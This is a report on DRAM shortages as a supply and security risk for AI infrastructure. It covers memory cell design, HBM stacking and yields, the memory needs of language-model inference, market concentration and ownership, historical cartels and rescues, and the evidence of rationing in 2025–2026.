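# DRAM shortages as a security and supply risk for computing and AI infrastructure

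## What DRAM is, how it is made and why AI needs so much of it

Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) is the working memory of nearly every computer. It holds the programs and data that a processor is using, and loses them when the power goes off. Phones, laptops, cars and servers all contain it, and three companies make most of the world's supply. The basic design dates from 1966, when Robert Dennard of IBM found that one transistor and one capacitor could hold a bit. For decades DRAM was a commodity whose price fell over the long run. AI has since created a new class of buyer. Large AI models run on accelerators, which are processors built for AI calculations, such as NVIDIA's GPUs. These carry a costly stacked form of DRAM, and their speed depends largely on how much of it they have and how quickly they can read it. A shortage therefore affects AI as well as ordinary computing, and how serious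 it can become depends on how producers make the chips and how fast they can make more.

### The memory cell

A DRAM chip stores each bit as the presence or absence of charge in a capacitor, and a transistor controls access to it. Each capacitor and its transistor form a cell, and the cells are arranged in a grid. A wire called the wordline runs along each row and switches on all its transistors together, while a wire called the bitline runs down each column and carries the charge to an amplifier. Because the bitline is long and the capacitor tiny, the charge shifts the bitline's voltage only slightly, and the amplifier has to turn that shift into a definite 1 or 0. Reading also drains the cell, so the chip must restore the value immediately, as *Autoformalizing Memory Specifications with Agents* (2026) explains.

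The capacitors leak charge even when nothing reads them, so memory systems refresh every row at a fixed interval, typically 64 or 32 milliseconds, and twice as often when the chip runs hotter than 85 °C, according to *An Empirical Framework for Quantifying DRAM Read-Disturbance-Induced System Failure Probability (QRD)* (2026). DRAM is called "dynamic" because of this refreshing, which uses energy even while the computer is idle.

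Processors have their own memory, static RAM (SRAM), on the same chip. SRAM needs no refresh, but it uses six transistors for each bit and takes up so much room that designers keep it for small, fast stores. To pack DRAM cells tightly, makers build the capacitors very narrow and tall, a shape that is impractical to combine with a processor's fast transistors (Li, Abdurraman and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Memory Specialization*). So DRAM comes on separate chips from separate production lines, and a company would have to convert a processor factory before it could make DRAM there.

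NAND flash, the long-term storage in phones and solid-state drives, keeps its data without power and holds far more than DRAM, but it is much slower. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, by Google engineers Ma and Patterson (2026), roughly compares the two: a flash card takes tens of microseconds to answer a read request, while DRAM takes 10 to 100 nanoseconds. Repeated writing also wears flash out, so it is unsuitable for data that change constantly.

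### DDR, LPDDR, GDDR and HBM

DRAM comes in four main types. In Semiconductor Engineering's *The Best DRAMs For Artificial Intelligence*, Frank Ferro of the chip-design company Cadence calls them "basically all the same memory technology underneath the hood". They differ in how the processor accesses the memory cells.

DDR is the general-purpose type, and it serves the central processors (CPUs) of servers and PCs, usually on plug-in modules. LPDDR runs at a lower voltage and has extra power-saving modes. Phones and cars use it, normally soldered to the board. GDDR feeds graphics cards, with much more bandwidth than DDR but a slower first response and limited capacity. These three make up conventional DRAM. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the stacked type, and it belongs almost entirely to data centres. Ma and Patterson's ballpark figures show how far apart the products are:

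| Product | Capacity | Bandwidth | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One HBM4 stack | 48 GB | 1,638 GB/s | 40 W |
| One DDR5 module | 64 GB | 51 GB/s | 12 W |
| One LPDDR5 module | 16 GB | 51 GB/s | 3 W |
| One flash card, for comparison | 4,096 GB | 4 GB/s (reading) | 50 W |

AI servers use other types of DRAM as well as HBM. NVIDIA lists an eight-GPU system with 2.3 TB of HBM4 for the GPUs and 1.5 TB of LPDDR5X for the CPU that manages them. AI data centres therefore compete with one another for HBM and with phone makers for LPDDR.

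### Wafers, yield and process generations

A memory factory, or fab, makes chips on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. It builds up many identical chips on each wafer, layer by layer, and then cuts them apart into dies. The supply of DRAM is a product of four numbers:

bits of DRAM = wafers processed × dies per wafer × bits per die × yield

Yield is the share of dies that work. It starts low on a new process and climbs as engineers find the causes of defects, so a fab that has just opened or changed process ships fewer working chips per wafer. Once existing buildings are full, processing more wafers requires a new fab, which takes years to build. Micron, the only large American producer, is building two plants in Idaho that will not open before 2027, according to CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*.

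The quicker route is to get more bits out of each wafer by printing smaller cells. Each such step is called a process generation. Recent generations are all labelled "10-nanometre class" and differ by a letter, which Samsung and SK hynix take from the Latin alphabet and Micron from the Greek. Micron's sixth, 1γ (1-gamma), uses extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres to print finer features and yields over 30% more bits per wafer than the generation before, according to Micron's *1 gamma technology brief*. *Samsung advances 1d DRAM roadmap; pilot production eyed by end-2027* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Samsung's seventh generation, 1d, is due to reach initial volume production by the end of 2027, with the first tools installed from the second quarter of that year.

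These gains come more slowly than they used to. Dies of 8 gigabits appeared in 2014, and Ma and Patterson estimate that quadrupling that capacity will take over ten years, whereas earlier fourfold increases took three to six. Li and colleagues argue that DRAM has stopped scaling altogether and that there is no technical route to a lower cost per byte. That seems too strong given Micron's 30% gain, but more bits per wafer do not guarantee cheaper bits, because the capacitor is so hard to shrink that the extra manufacturing difficulty can cancel out the saving.

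Producers also disagree about which cell layout to use next. Engineers measure a cell's area in units of F², where F is the smallest feature that a process can print. Moving from today's 6F² layout to 4F² would in principle fit 50% more cells into the same area. DIGITIMES's *Micron dismisses 4F-squared DRAM as CXMT presses ahead* (2026) reports that CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, is moving towards commercial production of 4F² cells. Micron argues that the capacitor problem undermines the cost advantage of 4F² cells, and it is staying with 6F² until it can build cells upwards in three dimensions.

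Producers and large buyers agree on a contract price for a set period. The spot price, which buyers pay to purchase immediately on the open market, moves much faster. A jump in spot prices may therefore not raise the price a company with a contract pays until that contract comes up for renewal.

### How HBM is built

An HBM stack consists of DRAM dies on top of a base die, which handles the traffic between the memory and the accelerator. The HBM4 standard, which the industry body JEDEC published in April 2025, allows 4 to 16 DRAM dies and up to 64 GB per stack. Vertical wires called through-silicon vias connect the layers. To form them, the producer makes thousands of microscopic holes in each die and runs an electrode through each hole. Tiny metal bumps join one die's electrodes to the next die's. ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report on a conference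 talk, gives more than 20,000 vias and 16,148 bumps at the base for an HBM4 stack about the size of a fingernail.

The whole stack can be at most 775 micrometres high. With 16 DRAM dies and a base die, that leaves less than 46 micrometres for each layer and its share of the gaps, so producers thin the dies by grinding their backs. The market research firm TrendForce notes that too much grinding degrades performance and makes the dies more sensitive to shock. Thin dies also bend. When SK hynix went from 8 to 12 layers in 2023, its engineers had to use dies 40% thinner with gaps 13% narrower, and they pressed a protective compound into the gaps under a vacuum with 70 tons of force. One of them recalled that yield was hard to secure early on.

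Stacking makes the yield problem worse because each added layer is another chance for a fault. If each layer bonded correctly 99% of the time, for example, 89% of 12-layer stacks and 85% of 16-layer stacks would have no bonding faults. At 97%, those figures would fall to 69% and 61%. A failed stack can also waste good dies. These losses help explain why a bit of HBM uses more wafer capacity than a bit of conventional DRAM. Producers rarely publish real yields, and most available figures come from the press. *삼성, HBM4E 수율 70% 넘겼다* (정 and 임, 2026), in South Korea's Financial News, reported that Samsung had passed 70% on HBM4E, the version that follows HBM4.

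The finished stack sits next to the accelerator on an interposer, a slice of silicon with much finer wiring than a circuit board can carry. The finer wiring makes room for many more data lines: an HBM4 stack has 2,048, while a DDR5 module has 64. At 6.4 gigabits per second on each line, the stack moves 1,638 GB per second and the module 51, a 32-fold difference. The short distance to the accelerator also saves energy. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, cite 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for fetching 64 bits from DRAM outside the chip, compared with a few picojoules for a calculation on them.

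The stacks share a package with the accelerator, so nobody can add memory later as they could with a PC. SK hynix tests each stack before shipping it so that a defective one does not ruin an expensive package. NVIDIA's current Rubin GPU carries eight 12-layer stacks, or 96 DRAM dies.

### Why AI needs capacity and bandwidth

A large language model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers set during training. When a user sends a prompt, the model first processes all of it in parallel, which keeps the accelerator's arithmetic units busy. It then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the accelerator must read the weights from memory again for every new token. Memory capacity determines whether the model fits, and memory bandwidth, the amount of data delivered per second, determines how fast it generates tokens.

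A model with 70 billion weights at one byte each fills 70 GB. According to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300*, NVIDIA's B300 accelerator has 268 GB of usable HBM and reads 8 TB per second. The model fits easily, but the accelerator can read all its weights at most 8,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 114 times a second. At one token per read, a single user working alone would get at most about 114 tokens a second, though some software techniques produce more than one token per read.

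The arithmetic units could process far more tokens. Each weight takes one multiplication and one addition per token, so a token requires 140 billion operations. Based on NVIDIA's specifications, a B300 can perform about 4.5 quadrillion operations per second at one-byte precision, enough for about 32,000 tokens. At 114 tokens a second, over 99% of that computing capacity goes unused. Conventional DRAM would be even slower, since twelve DDR5 modules working in parallel could hold the model but would allow fewer than nine passes a second.

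Operators narrow the gap by batching, or running many conversations at once, so that each pass through the weights produces one token for every conversation in the batch. With 32 conversations, 114 passes a second would produce about 3,650 tokens a second if the accelerator had to read only the weights.

They are not. To avoid recomputing the whole conversation for each token, the accelerator stores intermediate results for every token so far, in what engineers call the key-value cache. Each conversation has its own cache, and the accelerator must read that again at every step as well. Patel and Singh give its size:

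cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × bytes per number

The heads are the parallel parts of the mechanism by which the model relates tokens to one another. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head size of 128. At two bytes per number it stores about a third of a megabyte per token, or 1.3 GB for a conversation of 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB for one of 128,000. (The original Llama 3 could not handle contexts that long, so the larger figure illustrates the scaling.) Adding caches of this size to the example changes the result a good deal:

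| Conversations at once | Context of each, in tokens | Data to read per step | Steps per second, at most | Tokens per second for all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | very short | 70 GB | 114 | 114 |
| 32 | 4,000 | 113 GB | 71 | 2,270 |
| 147 | 4,000 | 267 GB | 30 | 4,400 |
| 1 | 128,000 | 113 GB | 71 | 71 |
| 4 | 128,000 | 242 GB | 33 | 132 |

The accelerator has room for 147 of the short conversations or four of the long ones. It produces over 30 times as many tokens when filled with short conversations as when filled with long ones. AI agents tend to need long contexts because they work through many steps and keep a record of them, and NVIDIA designed Rubin with such work in mind.

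Model designers have considerably reduced the memory their models need. Llama 2 7B, an older model in which every attention head keeps its own keys and values, would need 68.7 GB of cache at 128,000 tokens, while the slightly larger Llama 3 8B shares them among heads and needs 17.2 GB. Storing weights at four bits instead of eight halves their size, often with little loss of accuracy. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token, which saves bandwidth when few users share the accelerator but saves no capacity, because all the weights must stay in memory. Mixtral 8×7B, for example, uses 12.9 billion weights per token but stores 46.7 billion. But Ma and Patterson list several trends that increase memory use, including models that write out long reasoning before they answer and models that handle images and video.

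Some designers have tried to do without DRAM. While a model is writing its answer, using electricity for faster memory produces more text than using the same amount for calculation, according to *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026). Several companies have therefore built accelerators around large amounts of SRAM, which is faster than HBM but limited in capacity. The Groq 3 chip holds roughly 500 MB, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, so the 70 GB model would need about 140 of them for its weights alone. NVIDIA sells the chip as a companion to GPUs with HBM, and Ma and Patterson note that both Groq and its rival Cerebras had to add external DRAM to their earlier all-SRAM designs.

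Ma and Patterson calculate that the 64-bit computing speed of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. Rubin partly closes this gap. It has a bandwidth of 22 TB per second, 2.8 times that of the previous generation, so it could read the whole 70 GB model 314 times a second. But its capacity of 288 GB is little more than the B300's, and would hold five of the long conversations, compared with the B300's four.

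## Concentration: why three companies make most of the world's DRAM

Samsung, SK hynix and Micron earned 87% of the world's DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and no other company sells HBM in significant quantity. "Concentrated" usually refers to this small number of sellers, but it can also mean that two of the three companies are Korean, that nearly all the fabs are in East Asia, or that fewer companies make HBM than DRAM as a whole. These create different risks. The number of sellers affects prices and investment, ownership affects which government can give a company orders, and location determines which production an earthquake or blockade would stop. Ownership and location differ for Micron, an American company that makes most of its DRAM in Taiwan.

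### Market shares and the concentration index

Samsung had 37.8% of the quarter's $192.6 billion in DRAM revenue, SK hynix 28.7% and Micron 20.6%, according to TrendForce figures reported in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). Counterpoint, another research firm, puts CXMT's share at 9%, up from 5% a year earlier (박, 2026, *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*). That is consistent with TrendForce's figures, which leave just under 10% of revenue for everyone other than the three leaders and the small Taiwanese producers Nanya, Winbond and PSMC.

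Economists summarise such shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares:

index = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares, runs from near zero for a market of many tiny firms to 10,000 for a monopoly. In DRAM, the three leaders contribute 1,429, 824 and 424 points, CXMT 81 and the Taiwanese firms about 5, for a total of about 2,760. A market split equally among 3.6 firms would have the same index. The 2023 merger guidelines from the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, and DRAM would also have passed the older threshold of 2,500. In such a market, the agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points. Even if Samsung bought only Nanya, which has 2.2% of the market, the index would rise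 by about 160. The guidelines apply to mergers, and a high index does not put the existing companies in breach of any law.

The index was higher five years ago. Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Increases DRAM Market Share to 44% in Q3* gives TrendForce's shares for 2021, and Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) covers the quarters from mid-2025 to mid-2026:

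| Quarter | Samsung | SK hynix | Micron | CXMT | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2021 | 44% | 27.2% | 22.9% | not listed | 3,200 |
| Q2 2025 | 33% | 39% | 22% | 4% | 3,110 |
| Q3 2025 | 33% | 33% | 26% | 5% | 2,880 |
| Q2 2026 | 38% | 25% | 24% | 10% | 2,750 |
| Q3 2026 | 37.8% | 28.7% | 20.6% | 9% | 2,760 |

CXMT accounts for much of the change. Its share was below 1% in 2023, according to Financial News' *China’s CXMT Surpasses 10% DRAM Market Share* (2026). The three leaders together had 94% of the market in both 2021 and the second quarter of 2025, so the 95% figure that CSIS gives for them in 2026 is out of date.

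The DRAM market therefore became less concentrated just as DRAM became scarce. Concentration alone cannot explain the timing of the shortage, since the market had been at least as concentrated for years before. It could still explain why supply has been slow to respond, depending on how the few large producers decide what to build.

Revenue shares are also an imperfect guide to output. SK hynix's share fell from 39% to 25% in a year, but its production did not fall by a third. Financial News (2026) reported that the company's average price rose less than its rivals' in the second quarter of 2026 because HBM makes up a large proportion of its sales. Its share recovered to nearly 29% when cloud companies then paid sharply more for its other products. CXMT's share could also fall without any cut in its output, and Counterpoint expects some decline as the other companies ship more HBM4.

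### HBM has only three suppliers

In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix had 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, by Counterpoint Research's rounded figures. The concentration index for HBM alone is about 3,900, well above that for DRAM as a whole. A year earlier, when SK hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%, the index was about 4,760. Samsung may take the lead in 2027 because customers have responded well to its HBM4, according to ifeng's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), a report on Counterpoint's research, but that would not increase the number of suppliers.

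CXMT could become a fourth supplier. It aims to produce HBM from the end of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *CXMT’s blockbuster debut in Shanghai sets stage for next test* (2026). Digital Today reports that CXMT plans to use 60,000 wafers a month, a fifth of its capacity, for HBM3. It is sending HBM3 samples to Chinese chip designers such as Huawei. HBM3 is two generations behind HBM4, so buyers of the newest accelerators would still depend on the same three companies.

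The leading makers are moving away from older types of DRAM, and the Taiwanese producers Nanya, Winbond and PSMC are supplying those types instead. Nanya's revenue rose by 60% in one quarter. A maker of televisions or industrial controllers may therefore have suppliers that an AI company could not use, but these three together have only about 3% of the world's DRAM revenue.

### Where the owners are, and where the fabs are

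By ownership, Korean companies have 66.5% of DRAM revenue, American companies 20.6%, Chinese companies about 9% and Taiwanese companies about 3%. Treating each country as a single firm gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 4,940. This figure is more useful than the firm-level index to a government worried about what another government might order its companies to do, because Samsung and SK hynix compete with each other but are both subject to the South Korean government.

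The location of DRAM production is harder to measure because companies seldom publish output by site. OECD's *The chip landscape* counts wafer capacity by factory location, regardless of ownership. As of September 2025, Korea had capacity for 4.58 million memory wafers a month, as much as China (2.37 million) and Japan (2.21 million) combined. The United States was not among the top five. These figures are in eight-inch equivalents, although DRAM makers use twelve-inch wafers, which have 2.25 times the area. They also include NAND flash, which particularly inflates Japan's position because Kioxia, one of the largest producers there, makes only flash.

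China's total also includes foreign-owned plants. SK hynix, a Korean company, has about 30–35% of its DRAM capacity in China, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix’s Chongqing Sale Plan Signals a Global Production Reset* (2026). SemiMedia's *SK hynix completes Wuxi DRAM fab upgrade, enabling advanced 1a process production* (2026) reports that the company's Wuxi fab can process 180,000 to 190,000 wafers a month. CXMT can process about 300,000, so SK hynix owns nearly two-fifths of the two companies' combined DRAM capacity in China. Wuxi's capacity can be counted as Korean or Chinese, depending on whether the count goes by ownership or location, and both governments have some power over it.

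The two measures differ even more for Micron. The company said in its *Form 10-K* (2025), an annual report to US regulators, that fabs in Taiwan made a majority of its DRAM output in fiscal 2025. It also manufactures in Japan, Singapore, Malaysia, China, India and the United States, though not every site makes DRAM wafers. American ownership lets Washington subsidise and regulate the company and ask it for priority, but would not maintain supply if Taiwan's fabs stopped. A buyer who switched from SK hynix to Micron to avoid risks in Asia would mostly be replacing exposure to Korea with exposure to Taiwan.

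The United States makes less than 2% of the world's advanced memory, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Awards CHIPS Incentives to Micron*, and the department hoped to raise that share to about 10% by 2035. Micron gave the same figure for the American share of the world's memory on a display board for a public meeting, and added that it makes all of the American output. CSIS states that Micron makes less than 2% of its own memory supply in the United States and that federal investment should raise this to 10% in the next decade, but the 2% is a share of world output. For DRAM alone, the American share is less than 1% of global production, according to the department's *Micron Semiconductor Manufacturing Project, Clay, NY, Draft Environmental Impact Statement*.

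If Micron makes about 21% of the world's DRAM, using revenue as a rough stand-in for output, then 1% of world production is about 5% of Micron's, and 2% is about 10%. Micron aims to make 40% of its DRAM in the United States, according to EMSNow's *Micron celebrates official groundbreaking at New York megafab site*. For a company with a quarter of the world market, 40% of its output would be 10% of the world's, so the two targets seem to describe roughly the same plan, one as a share of Micron's output and the other as a share of the world's.

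The small American output also included no leading-edge DRAM as of June 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *President Trump Secures $200B Investment from Micron Technology for Memory Chip Manufacturing* (2025). Micron's Virginia plant mainly serves carmakers, industry and defence, which often need older types. The OECD counts 1.71 million wafers a month of memory capacity planned or under construction in the United States, second only to Korea's 2.36 million. If companies build all of it, the country would move up to fifth place.

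### Why so few producers survive

A new DRAM maker has to start on a large scale. The average fab for power chips, analogue chips or older processors handles 30,000 to 50,000 eight-inch wafers a month, while the OECD puts several of the memory fabs that Samsung, SK hynix and Micron are planning at 330,000 to 450,000. Fab owners must keep their expensive equipment busy, which is easier at a larger site. Micron estimated that building two fabs in New York instead of four would cost $3.3 billion more in equipment for the same output, because the machines would be idle more of the time. Micron submitted that estimate to support a subsidy for the four-fab site, so it had a reason to make the larger site look necessary, but its rivals have also chosen to build on this scale.

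DRAM makers must keep spending after a fab opens because each process generation needs new tools. Bloomberg's *Micron’s Capital Spending Growth Overshadows Booming Sales* (2026) reported that Micron expected to spend over $25 billion on capital in the fiscal year to August 2026 and at least $10 billion more the year after. Nanya's sales in the third quarter of 2026, multiplied by four, come to about $17 billion, so it could not match Micron even if it spent all its revenue. Siebert and Zulehner's *The Impact of Market Demand and Innovation* bases its economic model of the industry on the need for a DRAM maker to earn back what it has spent on each generation to stay in business.

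Size also lowers costs through experience, since a company that has made more chips tends to have a higher yield. Economists call this learning by doing. The best-known measurement for DRAM is by Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, who used quarterly shipments by 32 firms between 1974 and 1992. They assumed that a firm's cost depends on its accumulated experience, E, raised to a negative power:

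cost = constant × E^β, so each doubling of experience cuts cost by 1 − 2^β

They found an average cut of 20% per doubling, or a β of about −0.32. The rate varied from 10% to 27% across chip generations.

They also estimated how much firms learn from each other's production. In their model, a firm's own past output counts in full and other firms' output counts at a fraction, which they estimated at an average of 0.28 for firms in the same country and 0.32 for firms abroad. A company therefore learned over three times as much from each chip it made as from each chip a rival made, and the rival's location made little difference.

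Suppose one company has made 40 million chips, another 10 million and everyone else 50 million. If each company learned only from its own production, the larger company would have four times the smaller one's experience, or two doublings, and its costs would be 36% lower. If each chip made by others adds 30% as much experience as one of a company's own, the two companies have experience equivalent to making 58 million and 37 million chips, and the cost gap shrinks to about 13%.

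The study is limited as evidence about costs because Irwin and Klenow had no figures for what any firm spent. They inferred costs from prices and market shares, using a standard model in which a firm with a larger share must have lower costs. The model also assumes that firms have spare capacity, which is not true in a shortage. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, a later paper on the same industry, accounts for each firm selling several products at once and finds smaller learning effects, which are strongest early in a chip's life. No comparable estimate covers HBM, where the stacking has its own yield problems.

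Learning also doesn't explain why the same companies stay ahead for decades. Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation helped with the next in only two of the seven generations they studied, and then only slightly. If they are right, the leaders lose part of their advantage with each new generation. But they keep the money they made from the last one, which pays for the equipment for the next.

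A cost advantage of 13% matters more because buyers of conventional DRAM have few reasons to stay loyal to one supplier. Producers build it to common standards with matching connections, so customers can replace one company's chip with another's, and producers have to accept much the same price. If the smaller company in the example above has a cost of $100 and the larger one has a cost of $87, then at a price of $95 the larger company makes a profit of $8 and the smaller one loses $5. HBM is less interchangeable, because a supplier has to get its design accepted before the customer's product goes into production. Micron warns its investors that customers may exclude it altogether if it misses their schedule.

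Prices fall that far because supply reacts late and then cannot easily shrink. Producers order fabs when prices are high, and the fabs open together some years later, when demand may have weakened. Their owners keep running them anyway, since most of the cost is sunk and any price above the running cost is better than nothing. Micron's DRAM revenue was $11.0 billion in fiscal 2023 and $28.6 billion in fiscal 2025. To survive, a company has to get through years like 2023 and still fund the next generation. The weaker companies fail, and the survivors often buy their factories.

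### Exits and rescues

American companies went through this first. Intel launched the first widely successful DRAM chip in 1970 but left the business in 1985 as Japanese producers expanded and prices collapsed. Most of its American competitors left at about the same time. Texas Instruments and Micron stayed, helped somewhat by a 1986 agreement in which Japan accepted limits on cheap exports.

The Japanese state had helped its companies to catch up. According to Irwin and Klenow, the state telephone company, NTT, passed designs and production methods for two generations of DRAM to other Japanese firms at little cost. Many Americans thought at the time that such help let Japanese firms learn faster. Irwin and Klenow found no support for this in their data, since Japanese firms cut their costs no faster than others with the same experience. The help could still have given them a better starting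 point. Because firms learned as easily from foreign producers as from domestic ones, a government that subsidised its own producers also helped foreign ones learn, to some extent.

Japan also lost its lead when Samsung overtook its producers in the early 1990s. After a long slump, NEC and Hitachi merged their DRAM operations into a new company, Elpida. Toshiba sold its DRAM plant in Virginia to Micron in 2002. In Germany, Infineon spun off its memory business as Qimonda, which became insolvent in January 2009 after a price collapse, despite the state of Saxony's attempts to arrange a rescue. Japan gave Elpida public support that year, but the company went bankrupt in 2012 and Micron bought it.

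After the Asian financial crisis, the Korean government pushed Hyundai and LG to merge their chip businesses. The merged company, Hynix, nearly collapsed under its debts in 2001. Its creditors, several of them under state control, gave it new loans and exchanged debt for shares. The United States and the European Union considered this a subsidy and put duties on Hynix's chips in 2003. Hynix survived, joined the SK group in 2012 and is now the largest supplier of HBM. Without the rescue, Korea would probably have one large DRAM producer today instead of two.

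Taiwan's government supported chip research and encouraged several companies to enter DRAM, but they depended on foreign partners for their technology. In 2009 the government proposed merging them into one national company, but the plan failed. Micron eventually took over Inotera, a large Taiwanese producer, and had already acquired another Taiwanese fab when it bought Elpida. Micron is an American company that makes its DRAM in Asia largely because it bought the factories of competitors there that had failed or needed a partner.

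State support influenced which companies survived, but Elpida failed despite receiving it, while Hynix received it and recovered. Rescues seem to have worked best when the company had competitive technology and enough time for prices to rise again. It is hard to separate the effect of government support from that of timing.

CXMT is the newest case. Micron names Chinese state investment in CXMT as a possible cause of oversupply, though Micron itself has a US government award of up to $6.2 billion for its fabs in Idaho and New York. CXMT has also been lucky to expand during a shortage. Its gross margin was 89.5% in the third quarter of 2026, according to 박, so profits from the shortage are funding much of the expansion that an entrant would normally have to make at a loss. Its share of the market grew from below 1% to about 9% in three years, which is evidence against the view that nobody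 can enter. But earlier entrants also grew in booms, and CXMT has yet to go through a slump at its present size.

### Have the producers colluded?

Another possible explanation for high prices and cautious investment is collusion, which DRAM makers have engaged in before. After computer makers complained, the US Justice Department began an investigation in 2002 and uncovered a conspiracy to fix DRAM prices that had run from July 1998 to June 2002. Samsung, Hynix and Infineon pleaded guilty and paid fines of $300 million, $185 million and $160 million respectively. Elpida also pleaded guilty. Micron had taken part but cooperated with the investigators and was not fined, although one of its sales managers pleaded guilty to obstructing justice by withholding and altering documents. In 2010 the European Commission fined nine producers a total of more than €331 million over the same cartel and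 gave Micron immunity for reporting it.

All three of today's leaders were in the cartel, but the cartel does not explain how the industry shrank to three. A successful cartel raises prices, and higher prices keep weak producers in business, whereas the exits came when prices collapsed. The conspiracy was under way during the 2001 slump, when Hynix almost failed. Collusion more plausibly explains how a few survivors might behave once the others have gone.

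Later accusations have not succeeded so far. In 2018 buyers sued Samsung, SK hynix and Micron after the price of DRAM had nearly tripled in under two years. A court dismissed the case, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in March 2022 because the buyers had not offered enough plausible evidence of an agreement. On 25 June 2026 a buyer filed a new class action in California, accusing the same three companies of using a coordinated shift to HBM as cover for cutting production of older DRAM. No court has found these allegations to be true.

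US law prohibits agreements between competitors but allows each company to watch the others and reach the same decision independently, which makes uniform behaviour hard to interpret. CSIS describes the three companies' posture in the shortage as apparently uniform, with all of them favouring HBM and opposing government intervention. The companies could all shift to HBM without an agreement if each expects to earn more from it.

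Producers can also hold back investment without an agreement. Irwin and Klenow took a price elasticity of demand of 1.8 from earlier research. At that value, 1% more DRAM on the market lowers the price by about 0.56%, and every producer loses that percentage on its existing sales. Samsung, with 38% of sales, would bear 38% of the total loss, while CXMT would bear only 9%. A new fab is therefore a better investment for CXMT than for Samsung, even if it costs both the same. Large producers that have recently been through a slump have good reason to build slowly, and if three of them do so, they will look coordinated even if each decided alone.

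High profits do not prove collusion either. In the model that Irwin and Klenow used, an independent firm with a 38% share would have a margin of about 21% at that elasticity, and a monopoly or perfect cartel would have one of 56%. CXMT's gross margin is far above both. Gross margin is not quite the same measure, and demand may now be much less sensitive to price, but the main reason is probably that the model does not apply when fabs are full, because the price then rises until enough buyers drop out. CXMT is not a defendant in the 2026 lawsuit, so a producer can earn such margins without joining an agreement. This does not rule out a cartel, however, since producers outside a cartel also benefit from its high prices.

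The producers also no longer seem to be holding back on expansion. TrendForce reports that SK hynix's board approved 54.3 trillion won for two fabs in August 2026. Memory capacity planned or under construction in Korea equals about half of the country's existing capacity. Fortune (2026) mentions the risk of a glut if demand cools. Most of the main new fabs will not open until about 2028, according to ifeng, so the limited supply in 2026 reflects decisions that companies made several years earlier, when prices were low, and is weak evidence of what they are willing to build now.

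The three companies' market shares have also shifted considerably, which is unusual in a cartel that divides up a market. Samsung more than doubled its share of HBM in a year, with most of the gain coming from SK hynix's share. This is some evidence of competition in HBM, though the companies could still be coordinating on older chips. To show that they coordinated, the plaintiffs would need evidence that the companies communicated about output, or that they made decisions that made sense only if the others had promised to do the same, such as turning away profitable orders while equipment stood idle.

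## Shortage: what it is, and who goes without

In a DRAM shortage, buyers willing to pay the going price cannot get the volume they want, and producers decide who gets the chips. When DRAM is only expensive, a hospital or an army can still get it by spending more. The contract price of a common DRAM chip rose more than fivefold between October 2025 and September 2026, but a high price does not by itself mean there is a shortage.

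If prices moved freely, shortages would not last, because prices would rise until enough buyers gave up. DRAM spot prices behave roughly like this, but contract prices adjust more slowly. Many large buyers also have long-term agreements that reserve volume for several quarters or years and often limit the price. When the contract price is too low to balance supply and demand, producers have to ration. Contract buyers can therefore be short of DRAM while some is still available on the spot market to anyone who pays enough.

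### How to recognise a shortage

An unfilled order is good evidence of a shortage. Team Group, a Taiwanese module maker, buys chips from the big producers and assembles them into plug-in modules. Its chief executive, Gerry Chen, said in November 2026, "We have contracts but can't get enough volume" (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). Team Group was buying the rest of its chips on the spot market at 30% to 50% above the contract price.

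A 16-gigabit DDR5 chip cost $48 under contract in September. Suppose a module maker orders 100 chips at that price, receives 70 and buys the other 30 on the spot market at a 40% premium. It pays an average of $53.76 per chip, 12% more than planned. A buyer of that size can cover its shortfall at a moderate extra cost as long as the spot market has chips to sell. Chen expects even this option to fail by mid-2027. His forecasts deserve some skepticism, because rising prices have just brought his company record revenue and it gains when customers rush to buy. His admission that Team Group cannot get its contracted volume is more credible because it is unlikely to attract customers.

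SK hynix reportedly sold its entire 2026 output and stopped taking new orders for its main memory products, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*. In late 2025, shops in Tokyo's Akihabara electronics district limited how much memory each customer could buy. TrendForce found producers' stocks nearly depleted in November 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Maintains Top DRAM Market Share for Third Consecutive Quarter*. It found them at historic lows in the second quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026). This suggests that producers were not hoarding finished chips to push up prices, though it does not rule out that they limited production.

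Unfilled orders can exaggerate a shortage, because worried buyers order more than they need. In the second quarter of 2026, American cloud companies were stockpiling DRAM they could not yet use because a lack of CPUs was delaying server assembly. They kept buying because they expected 2027 to be worse, according to TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026). In late 2025, Lenovo held about 50% more memory than normal. This extra demand can disappear quickly once buyers stop worrying. Lead times, the waits between order and delivery, are a similarly unreliable measure of shortage when large customers reserve capacity years ahead.

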